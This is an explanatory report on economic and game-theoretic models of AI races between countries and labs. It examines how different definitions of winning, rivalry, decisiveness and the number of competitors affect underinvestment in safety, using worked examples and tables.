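# How different definitions of winning change safety incentives in an AI race

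## How a race can leave too little for safety

An AI race is a competition in which companies or countries spend heavily to get ahead of one another in AI. Researchers who study these races worry mainly about safety, because the computing power, staff and time used to get ahead are no longer available for testing a system or learning how to control it. In most of their models, every competitor has the same aim, usually to be first with the most capable system. Real competitors describe more varied aims. Some want the strongest AI, while others want AI used throughout their own economy, or want the rest of the world to use their products. If one country wants the strongest AI and another wants the most widely used AI, whether their competition still reduces safety depends on how racing does so and how each country's idea of winning affects that process.

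### Why competitors spend too little

A developer with no rivals would still spend something on safety, since safer products sell better and the law may make a company pay for accidents. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes this point and argues that competitive pressure can push safety spending below that level.

In a simple example constructed for this report, each of two countries would lose 100 in a disaster. One country moves some engineers from safety to work that helps it get ahead. This improves its chance of winning by an amount worth 1.5 to it, but adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster. Its expected loss from the added risk is 1, so it gains 0.5 overall. The other country bears the same expected loss of 1, and loses another 1.5 because its chance of winning has fallen. It has the same reason to move its own engineers. Once both have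 done so, their chances of winning are back where they began, but the chance of disaster is two percentage points higher, which leaves each country worse off by 2.

The safety shortfall is the gap between the safety that competitors choose and the level that would be best for them jointly. Economists would call this underinvestment. Part of the shortfall comes from a shared hazard, a chance of disaster that harms every competitor no matter who causes it, but each country weighs only the harm to itself. The rest comes from the prize, because much of what one side gains by hurrying is the other's loss.

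Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the two causes in a model of competing AI laboratories. With three labs, each counts only a third of the danger its speed adds. In an illustrative calibration, the labs finish a stretch of development in 18 months, while a common rule set for their joint benefit would have them take 69 months. If full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, Gan attributes 65 percent of the resulting difference in risk to the contest for the prize. The share falls to 44 percent if full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance. Gan assumed the racing speed and fitted the strength of the contest to it, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and do not measure the industry. Still, they suggest that the prize matters a good deal, and what counts as the prize depends on how a competitor defines winning.

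### A game with two countries

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country reaches AGI first and receives a payoff A, while the other receives B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, less than half. If either or both accelerate, each country's payoff falls by c because of the added danger.

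Let A be 12, B be 2 and x be 0.2 (numbers derived here). Before the cost of danger, a country with even odds expects 7, a country that accelerates alone expects 10, and the one it leaves behind expects 4. With c at 2, the payoffs are these, country 1's first:

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 7, 7 | 2, 8 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |

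Country 1 does better by accelerating whatever country 2 does. It gets 8 instead of 7 if country 2 doesn't accelerate, and 5 instead of 2 if country 2 does. Country 2 faces the same choice, so both accelerate and get 5, although both would have got 7 if neither had accelerated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual acceleration is its only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither country can gain by changing its own choice alone.

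If c rises to 4, accelerating alone brings 6, which is less than the 7 from mutual restraint, so mutual restraint also becomes an equilibrium. But if the other side accelerates, joining in brings 3 and holding back brings 0. Either outcome can last, and each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The threshold between this game and the previous one is c = (0.5 − x)(A − B), which here is 0.3 times 10, or 3. The prize affects this threshold only through A − B, the gap between coming first and coming second.

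Once country 2 has accelerated, country 1 loses c whatever it does, so c doesn't affect its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this argument to a winner-takes-all race, where the catastrophe term is the same in every player's payoff, so its size doesn't affect whether to wait or deploy. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, similarly find that with enough competitors, firms race even when achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda's explanation, in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part. The argument is weaker the more one side's restraint reduces the danger. If every additional racer makes disaster more likely, holding back lowers the risk somewhat even when a rival is racing at full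 speed.

The same condition decides whether a difference in goals helps. Abraham and colleagues give both countries identical payoffs and leave unequal ones for later work, but their game extends easily to that case (derived here). Suppose c is still 2 but country 2 cares less about being first, so that A is 6 for country 2 and still 12 for country 1. Against a cautious rival, country 2 would gain only 1.2 by accelerating, at a cost of 2, and would hold back. But country 1 accelerates whatever country 2 does. Country 2 then gets 2 by joining in and 0.8 by staying behind, so both countries accelerate, just as they do when A is 12 for both. The result changes if a second accelerator adds a further 1.5 to the cost that each country bears. Joining in then brings country 2 only 0.5, less than the 0.8 it gets by staying behind, so it stays at the baseline while country 1 still accelerates.

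### From two choices to a contest

Countries can choose among many speeds, so economists often describe races as contests, in which players spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024) stress in *Experimental Research on Contests* that players cannot recover this spending, whatever the outcome. The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* gives each contestant a payoff of pV − g, where p is its chance of winning, V is how much it values the prize and g is what it spends. A contestant keeps spending until one more unit raises pV by exactly one. The simplest way to represent a difference in goals is to give the two sides different values of V for the same prize.

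The value of a lead depends on decisiveness, which is how reliably a small advantage in speed wins the race. In a common model, a player's chance of winning is its effort raised to some power, divided by the sum of everyone's efforts raised to that power. In an example calculated here, one side's effort is 60 and the other's is 40. With a power of 0, each side has an even chance. With a power of 1, the side making more effort wins 60 percent of the time, and with a power of 5, about 88 percent. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, expect high decisiveness when a new technology is a new version of an existing one, because everyone can see how research effort turns into results. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

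The leader is the side ahead in capability, and the laggard is the side behind. Models differ on which of them creates the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the danger depends on how far the more capable of two firms has moved beyond a slowly rising safety threshold, so a laggard can run at full speed without adding to the danger until it catches up. In Gan's model, every lab contributes to the danger, so a country that has given up on the frontier may still be a hazard, though it would be harmless in Fudenberg and Koh's. A side's position may also affect how readily it cuts corners on safety. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) examines this question for races between states.

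### What counts as winning

Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, identify five races between the United States and China, one of which is the sprint to AGI. To study incentives, it helps to separate two prizes. The frontier prize is what a side gains by having the most capable system first, and the diffusion prize is what it gains by having its AI widely used, at home or abroad. Common definitions of "winning" weight these prizes differently, and each definition changes a different part of the model.

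The most familiar meaning of winning is being first to a decisive capability that would let its owner dominate everyone else. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) attributes to national security circles the belief that a sprint to AGI will settle the competition within a few years. In the game, this belief makes A very large and B small. Sceptics in effect argue that B is larger than it looks. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and a Lowy Institute essay predicts that Chinese laboratories will follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. Raising B from 2 to 8 in the example above reduces the temptation to accelerate from 3 to 1.2, which is below the cost of 2 and so removes the prisoner's dilemma.

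Others measure victory by share of world use. Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, who would count it as winning if 80 percent of the world used the American technology stack, meaning the chips, data centres, models and software on which AI runs. Kennedy (2026), in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, likewise puts worldwide deployment ahead of having the most capable model. This definition changes which contest a side enters. In the standard model, a prize that can be divided draws as much effort as one that goes whole to the winner, so a 60 percent share of a market worth 100 draws the same effort as a 60 percent chance of all of it. The kind of effort that wins could still make the contest gentler. Kennedy counts reliability among the things that bring adoption, and to that extent some spending on safety also helps a side win. But buyers have less reason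 to pay for protection against a disaster that would strike everyone.

If winning means achieving the greatest gain in productivity, countries may not strictly be competing, since one country's more efficient factories take nothing directly from another's. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, defines success as the most net benefit over time, after subtracting losses from AI accidents, and argues that a country that loses the short-term race could still pull ahead by managing those accidents better. Under this definition, countries have more to lose. Gan's model also includes something to lose, a stake that each lab keeps if there is no disaster, whoever wins. The larger that stake is relative to the prize, the less a lab gains from speed. However, many of the accidents Jackson has in mind fall well short of catastrophe, and the measures that prevent them may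 not be the ones that keep a very capable system under control.

Independence from foreign suppliers is a more modest aim. Scott's *Beyond the Space Race* describes how governments across the Global South seek digital sovereignty and how Chinese open models reduce reliance on American technology. A country with this aim needs systems that are good enough, and it gains little from extra speed beyond that point. Once it has those systems, a rival's lead also hurts it less, which means a higher B in the game. It may still have to join the contest to build chips and models to get them.

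The last motive is the wish not to be dominated, which depends on how bad it is to lose. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this enmity. They set the value of winning safely at 1, of disaster at 0, and of a rival's safe victory at 1 minus enmity, so at the maximum enmity of 1 a side regards losing as no better than disaster. Fear of losing can push a country to race as hard as ambition does. A country that values first place at 6 and second place at −4 has the same gap of 10 as the country in the table, and makes the same choices (derived here). This holds in the game of Abraham and colleagues, where somebody always builds AGI even if both sides hold back. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead treats mutual restraint as a pause in which nobody builds it. Fear of losing then gives neither side a reason to break a pause that the other is keeping, though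 it is still a reason to build if the other side builds.

### Where opinions divide

Views differ on what happens when the two sides want different things. The hopeful view is that differing goals make the race safer, because each side has less to take from the other. Yang, a professor at George Washington University, even calls it a mistake to speak of a race when America pursues the frontier and China pursues diffusion. The opposite view is that differing goals add danger, since they can open a second contest and leave the keener side with no partner in restraint. A more sceptical view is that nobody should rely on the difference, because governments change their aims and the prizes may be linked, so that winning one helps to win the other. Strong models attract users, who bring in the money and data for stronger models.

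The remaining view is that both sides misjudge what winning is worth. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also make such a race extremely dangerous, and that the rivals face a trust problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma. According to the LessWrong post, if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of disaster is enough to make a mutual pause stable, provided each side is confident the other will keep to it.

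Much of the disagreement depends on two factual questions. The first is how a side responds to a rival that wants the prize more. It may spend more to keep up, or it may become discouraged and spend less, which lets the stronger side spend less too. Chowdhury and colleagues report that experiments have found this discouragement effect, mostly among the weaker contestants. The second is whether the danger comes from building more capable systems or from using them widely. A rival that wants only diffusion is less worrying if the danger comes from building, but it may be the larger part of the problem if the danger comes from widespread use.

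## What the models predict when both sides want the same prize

A race in which every competitor wants the same prize equally is a useful baseline for judging what differing goals change. In formal models of this case, rivalry consistently makes competitors less careful. The models differ on whether more rivals make matters worse and on how much one competitor can achieve by holding back.

### A race that the laggard makes dangerous

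*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model, often extended by later researchers, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.4 has a 60 percent chance of causing one. The other teams' precautions don't affect the outcome because they never finish their AIs.

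On the enmity scale described earlier, each team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. Every team has the same enmity, e.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader's is higher by D. To overtake, the laggard has to choose a level of safety more than D below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, the laggard can therefore win with a safety just under s − D, which is also its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. It stays behind as long as

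(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, or equivalently s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

In an example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. If the leader tried 0.7, the laggard would expect a payoff of 0.35 from staying behind and almost 0.5 from overtaking, so it would overtake. At 0.4, the laggard expects 0.2 either way and gains nothing by overtaking. The leader wins, but it accepts a 60 percent chance of disaster only because the laggard would overtake it if it were safer. With a lead of 0.5, the leader could take every precaution. If the lead stayed at 0.2 but enmity rose to 1, its safety would be only 0.2.

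As in the two-country game, firms' behaviour depends on the gap between winning and losing. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show this by adding to the model a pledge that the winning firm will give part of its profits to good causes. Suppose the pledge covers half the profits, and every firm regards money spent on those causes as 20 percent as bad as a disaster (both numbers are again chosen for this report). Winning safely is now worth 0.9 instead of 1, while a rival's safe victory is worth 0.65 instead of 0.5. With the same lead of 0.2, the leader can raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.72 before the laggard has a reason to overtake. If the pledge had lowered both payoffs in the same proportion, neither firm would have changed its behaviour.

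### More rivals and more information

Nobody knows in advance how large the leader's margin will be, so Armstrong and colleagues also average over the teams' possible capabilities, drawing each one at random from a range that starts at 0. The table below shows the chance of disaster in percent, calculated for this report by applying their formulas to a range from 0 to 1. With this range, the greatest possible difference in capability equals the gain from dropping all precautions.

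| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, two teams | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| Enmity 1, five teams | 80 | 83 | 83 |
| Enmity 0.5, two teams | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| Enmity 0.5, five teams | 60 | 72 | 67 |

In every column, a race among five teams is more dangerous than a race between two. When all capabilities are public, a larger field usually leaves a smaller gap between the top two teams. When nobody knows them, each team in a larger field is less likely to win, so its own lack of precautions is less likely to matter. However, extra teams make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and skill counts for much more than caution. In that case, only weak teams skimp on precautions, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

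Surprisingly, teams can become less safe when capabilities are public. With an enmity of 0.5, two teams that know nothing about capabilities, even their own, take every precaution. If one team cut its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning would rise by a point, and winning instead of losing is worth 0.5 to it. But half the time it would have won anyway, and then the cut would only have added a point of risk. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the team has no reason to cut safety. When capabilities are public, the leader sometimes finds a rival close behind, and at a lead of 0.05 its safety drops to 0.1. Cases like this account for much of the 42 percent in the table.

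Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They also suggest favouring lines of research in which cutting corners saves little time. In the full-information case, the risk depends only on the range of skill divided by enmity, so doubling that range lowers the risk as much as halving enmity (derived here).

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

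Safety slows a team down in that model, but the team has no budget to divide. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give each firm limited resources to split between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending more on safety delays AGI but lowers the chance that it leads to catastrophe once achieved. They then divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms. Each firm spends a larger part of its share on speed because it has more rivals to beat, so the industry spends less on safety in total.

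A hypothetical example shows why firms keep racing even when there are so many of them that achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that wins, and every firm loses 1,000 in a catastrophe. With four firms racing, the chance of catastrophe is 12 percent, and a fifth would raise it to 13 percent. At 13 percent, even a firm certain to win would expect to lose 43, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if the fifth firm stays out, it still expects to lose 120 from the risk the other four create. If it joins and has a one in five chance of winning, it expects to lose about 113, so it joins.

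More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on how many firms are racing. Extra resources lower the risk when there are fewer firms than the number at which the expected value turns negative, and raise it when there are more. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that taxing or restricting resources isn't always the answer. With few firms in the race, a firm with more resources can spend more on both safety and speed, so limits on computing power could backfire unless governments also consider how many firms will be using it.

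A year earlier, Polborn, one of the three authors, had reached a different conclusion about how the number of players affects safety. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player decides how tightly to restrict its own version of a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more useful in the competition, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The danger depends only on the least restricted version. If the players are evenly matched and the contest is moderately decisive (a power of 1 in the formula given earlier), making one version 1 percent stronger raises its owner's chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points with two players and 0.16 points with five. But the player that loosens its restrictions first faces the whole of the added danger, however many rivals it has. More players therefore lead to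 more caution, at least if each would lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain by winning.

A third serious competitor could make a race between two countries more or less dangerous, depending on how the danger arises. It would probably add to the danger if it drew on the same chips and engineers, or if each country then felt responsible for a smaller part of the risk. But in Polborn's setting, two players are the worst case. The models differ less on the effect of decisiveness. Polborn finds that if a small advantage is decisive enough, every player loosens its restrictions as far as it can, even when winning is worth very little compared with the harm from a catastrophe.

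### When two firms can hold back together

Competitors in the models above choose their safety once and cannot respond to what the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. There is no danger until one of them passes the slowly rising safety threshold described earlier. A firm can race or pace itself by moving along with the threshold. Its profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

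The outcome depends on how the danger compares with what a firm gains from speed. In one of their illustrations, the threshold rises at half of full speed. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2 for each unit of capability, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1. If both firms race, each gains on the threshold by half a unit in every period, which adds 0.5 × (2 − 1), or 0.5, to its rate of profit growth. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up 0.5 × 2, or 1. These two numbers mark off three cases:

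| Danger from racing, as a constant rate per period | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing only |

In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the danger is 0.9 and the leader slows down while its rival never does. The leader ends up with 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. This is the coordination problem from the two-country game, spread over time. Pacing also requires the leader to wait while the laggard races to draw level, and the leader won't wait if safety is too far behind.

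When the danger is below 0.5, both firms prefer racing rather than being trapped into it, because a disaster would cost them only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about everyone else's losses. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. A government has more to lose in a disaster than a company's revenue, so if it takes the danger seriously, it should be more willing than a firm to hold back.

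Faster progress on safety, greater danger and greater patience all favour pacing. But greater danger may make people less patient. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites research by Growiec and Prettner in which a higher risk of extinction makes people discount the future more heavily and invest less in reducing the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this impatience would favour racing and so offset some of the deterrent effect of greater danger.

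Information has the opposite effect here from what Armstrong and colleagues found. If a firm can hide a new system until release, it can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, the two firms may then be able to keep pacing only if the delay before release is short. Outside evaluators who track a company's unreleased models would help, because its rival would learn sooner that it had sped up. The results differ because a team that chooses its safety once can use news of a close rival only to decide how many corners to cut, while firms that can respond to each other can also make their own restraint conditional on the other's.

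### How much of the danger comes from the prize

Changing what competitors want should make a large difference if they race mainly to win, and a smaller one if they race mainly because others will bear most of the harm. Gan tries to measure the two causes in a model where each lab gives a fixed 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and divides the rest between capability research and customers. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead over a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by 2.5. Delay gives safety research time to catch up, so up to a point each extra month lowers the total danger.

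A lab will wait another month only if doing so reduces the danger enough. Under a common rule that serves the labs' joint interest, a 0.25 percent reduction justifies the wait. A lab racing against two others requires 8.3 percent. Of this, 0.25 points compensate for the wait itself, 0.5 points arise because the lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and 7.5 points compensate for falling behind in the race.

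In the scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, racing labs put half their computing power into capability research. The common rule lowers the chance to about 6 percent and stretches development from 18 months to 69. Gan then removes one cause at a time. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the risk would fall to 12 percent, which would close 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if each lab first took full account of the danger from its own research, the risk would fall to 33 percent with the contest for the prize still in place, and removing that contest would then close only 39 percent of the gap.

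The two answers differ because the causes reinforce each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it adds gives every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize, three times as much weight relative to that danger. The 65 percent given earlier is the average over both orders. In the scenario with a lower chance of catastrophe, the average is 44 percent, so the neglected harm to others is the larger cause.

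The inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, but no strength of contest would lead them to do so if the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12 percent or the whole period lasted less than about 13 months. The exact shares therefore deserve little weight.

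If a head start counts for half as much and everything else stays the same, the risk under racing drops from 75 to 49 percent. If it counts for twice as much, the risk rises to 81 percent. In this model, a smaller prize also makes racing much safer when it is smaller for every lab. The risk drops to 49 percent if the prize makes up a quarter of what the labs have at stake instead of half.

Gan's results are less encouraging about measures that don't change the prize. If every lab had to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the labs would raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent and leave less for customers. The risk would fall to 54 percent, whereas a common rule on speed with the same share for safety would reduce it to 4 percent.

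One lab's restraint also has a limited effect. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to a safer, slower course. In Gan's example, when one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk is still 57 percent. If one lab slows only slightly, its rivals might even speed up. With three labs, this happens when the prize is less than three times the stake each lab keeps if there is no disaster. With two labs, the same formula implies that the rival slows down at least a little, whatever the size of the prize (derived here). This is somewhat encouraging for a race between two countries, provided that both want the prize equally.

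### Where equal valuations enter

These models assume equal valuations in different ways. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team values its own success at 1 and has the same enmity towards every other team. They mention unequal enmity as a possible refinement but don't pursue it. Gan gives every lab the same prize and the same stake. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a single critical number of firms beyond which AGI has a negative expected value, which fits an industry where all firms value AGI equally.

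Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same profit function in most of their analysis, but let profits differ in one result. In that case, unless the danger is high enough to rule out racing, permanent pacing can't last if either firm would do better under mutual racing, however much the other would gain from pacing.

Polborn's model allows the most variation in how players value victory. All players still end up with equally loose restrictions, because a player that is more careful than its rivals lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. How loose those restrictions become depends only on the player that most wants to win.

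## The view that different goals make the race safer

Several analysts of Chinese technology policy doubt that the United States and China have the same goal. If they are right, models that assume every competitor has the same goal may overstate the danger of the race. Contest theory gives this view some support, because competitors often compete less hard when one of them cares less about winning. The size of this effect depends on how the difference in their goals arises and on how decisive the race is.

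### Different lanes

Selina Xu, a technology analyst who writes about Chinese AI, said on a Center for Humane Technology podcast that Americans are wrong to think the US and China are both racing to AGI. Xu pointed out that China's national AI Plus plan doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on using AI in manufacturing, science and government. "They aren't trying to build AGI. They're trying to make a profit," Xu said, but cautioned that it is hard to know exactly what China's top leaders think.

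Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow, describes a similar contrast in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Chinese developers are also rushing to build strong models, but Chan sees them competing mainly on efficiency, adoption, and putting AI into cars, phones and robots. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), he calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". In his view, China takes AI very seriously as a way to strengthen its economy, but AGI is not its overriding goal. Rapley's *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (2026) compares the two countries to athletes in separate events, with America running sprints and China a marathon.

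A country with China's aims would lose less by coming second at the frontier. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* explains that China could make large productivity gains by building AI into its leading industries, even if its best models lagged. In the two-country game described earlier, this shrinks the difference in payoff between first and second place, so the country has less reason to accelerate.

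China's choice also reflects what it can afford. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. American export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy. On the podcast with Xu, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that if China meant to stake everything on AGI, it wouldn't encourage local officials everywhere to use its few chips in hospitals and factories.

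People who hold this view often add that describing AI development as a single race creates pressure to race. Sheehan outlined an extreme case in which each side believes the other is racing without guardrails and drops its own to keep up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too. The podcast's host, Tristan Harris, recalled the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. An American government report had warned of a vast Soviet arsenal, and the United States greatly accelerated its own nuclear build-up, but the Soviet Union turned out to have only four intercontinental missiles.

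The idea of a race can also weaken regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) describes AI companies using similar arguments to call for an end to state regulation. Kulacki's *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (2025) adds that the idea of a race has made cooperation with China unthinkable to many people in the American government and AI industry.

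R. David Edelman, a former technology official in the Obama administration, went further on the Brookings podcast and said the race was largely a justification that Americans give for their policies after the fact. If he is right, a more accurate picture of China would do less to change those policies, because the United States would have other reasons for them. Edelman thought the idea of a race was built more deeply into Chinese policy than into American policy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also objects that China has not given up on AGI, even though it leads in spreading AI through society.

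### When one country wants the prize less

A lottery contest is the simplest way to work out what follows if Xu and Chan are right about China's aims. In this contest, a country's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort put into speed, which is the earlier contest formula with a power of 1.

Country 1 values the prize at V1 and makes an effort of g1, while country 2 values it at V2 and makes an effort of g2. Country 1's expected payoff is

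V1 × g1/(g1 + g2) − g1.

As before, it adds effort until one more unit only just pays for itself, which happens when

V1 × g2/(g1 + g2)² = 1.

For country 2, the condition is V2 × g1/(g1 + g2)² = 1. Both can hold only if V1 × g2 equals V2 × g1, so the countries' efforts are in the same proportion as their valuations. Solving for each effort gives

g1 = V1²V2/(V1 + V2)² and g2 = V1V2²/(V1 + V2)²,

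and the total is V1V2/(V1 + V2). Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, derive a more general version for any number of players with different costs. The table applies the formulas to five pairs of valuations.

| Valuations | Keener country's effort | Other country's effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
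| 12 and 8 | 2.88 | 1.92 | 4.80 |
| 15 and 5 | 2.81 | 0.94 | 3.75 |
| 10 and 5 | 2.22 | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| 20 and 10 | 4.44 | 2.22 | 6.67 |

A country that values the prize at 10 makes an effort of 2.5 against a rival that values it equally. If the rival's valuation falls to 5, the country can relax a little, and its effort drops to 2.22. If the rival's valuation rises to 20, the country's effort also drops to 2.22, but because it is less likely to win, which is the discouragement effect mentioned earlier. These two responses explain why lopsided contests often draw less effort than even ones.

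Total effort still rises when the valuations go from 10 and 10 to 20 and 10, because the keener country adds more than the other takes away. A gap in goals therefore helps if it comes from China caring less about the frontier, but does harm if it comes from America caring more. The harm is limited because total effort always stays below the lower of the two valuations. If one country values the prize at only 5, total effort cannot get back up to 5, however much the other country values it.

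Small differences in valuation reduce total effort very little. Moving from 10 and 10 to 12 and 8 lowers it by only 4 percent. At 15 and 5, the country that values winning more makes more effort than it did when valuations were equal, so the whole reduction comes from its rival. The lower total is less reassuring if the danger depends mainly on the country that is moving fastest.

In the version with different costs, a country's behaviour depends on its valuation divided by its cost per unit of effort. If China valued the frontier at 10 but its cost per unit were twice America's, it would behave exactly as if it valued the frontier at 5 and had the same costs as America. Total effort would be 3.33 in either case. Some of the restraint that people attribute to China's goals could therefore come from its shortage of chips, and might end when the shortage does.

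The order of moves matters too. The countries in these examples choose their efforts at the same time, but a country that publicly commits first can try to discourage its rival. *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (2019) compares contests that reveal different amounts about earlier efforts, and finds that total effort is highest when players move one after another and see all earlier efforts. Early movers work harder to discourage later ones, who cut back by less than the early movers added.

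Suppose two countries value the prize at 15 and 5. If the keener one moves first, it would choose an effort of 5 (derived here). Any effort would then leave its rival worse off, so the rival gives up. Total effort is 5, the same as when both countries value the prize at 10, but the keener country makes all of it. If the less keen country moves first, total effort is only 2.5. The case for the hopeful view is therefore weaker if the country that most wants the frontier can move early and visibly, perhaps by building very large data centres.

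### When the fastest country always wins

In a lottery contest, the country that makes less effort can still win. The all-pay auction is the other extreme, with the highest possible decisiveness. The country that makes more effort is certain to win, however small its lead, and neither country can recover its effort.

Neither country can settle on a single level of effort here, so in equilibrium both have to be unpredictable. If country 1 values the prize at 15 and country 2 values it at 5, country 2's effort will never exceed 5, and country 1 could guarantee victory with an effort just over 5. Country 2 would then make no effort, and country 1 would want to cut its own almost to zero. But country 2 could beat that with a slightly larger effort.

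*Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2023) gives a general method for solving such games, building on work that began with Baye, Kovenock and de Vries in 1996. In this example, country 1 is equally likely to choose any effort from 0 to 5, for an average of 2.5. Country 2 makes no effort two-thirds of the time and otherwise chooses the same way as country 1, for an average of 0.83. Their expected total effort is 3.33.

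Neither country can improve on this. If country 2 spends 3, its 60 percent chance of winning is worth 3, so it breaks even. If country 1 spends 3, its chance of winning is about 87 percent, which is worth 13 and leaves it with 10, the same as if it spent 5 and always won.

When both countries value the prize at 10, each is equally likely to choose any effort from 0 to 10, and their expected total effort is 10. The next table uses the same method to compare the two kinds of contest.

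| Valuations | Total effort, lottery contest | Expected total effort, all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| 15 and 5 | 3.75 | 3.33 |
| 10 and 5 | 3.33 | 3.75 |
| 20 and 10 | 6.67 | 7.50 |

Changing the two countries' valuations from 10 and 10 to 15 and 5 lowers total effort by a quarter in the lottery contest and by two-thirds in the all-pay auction. In the all-pay auction, total effort falls even if one country's valuation rises from 10 to 20 and the other's stays at 10. The country with the higher valuation still averages 5, but its rival's average effort falls from 5 to 2.5 because it gives up so often. Different goals therefore help most in highly decisive races, which Emery-Xu and colleagues and Polborn also consider the most dangerous.

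The argument about labels is also stronger when a narrow lead is enough to win, because mistaking a marathon runner for a sprinter then raises a country's effort much more. A country that values first place at 10 averages an effort of 5 if it thinks its rival values first place equally, but only 2.5 if it thinks its rival values it at 5. In the lottery contest, the same change of belief lowers its effort only from 2.5 to 2.22.

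Among sceptics of the race, Asia Society argues that AI development is continuous, with no single threshold that makes whoever crosses it all-powerful, and Edelman expects no clear moment when everybody will know that AGI has arrived. If they are right, the lottery contest is the better model of the race. The race would be milder to begin with, but different goals would also do less to calm it.

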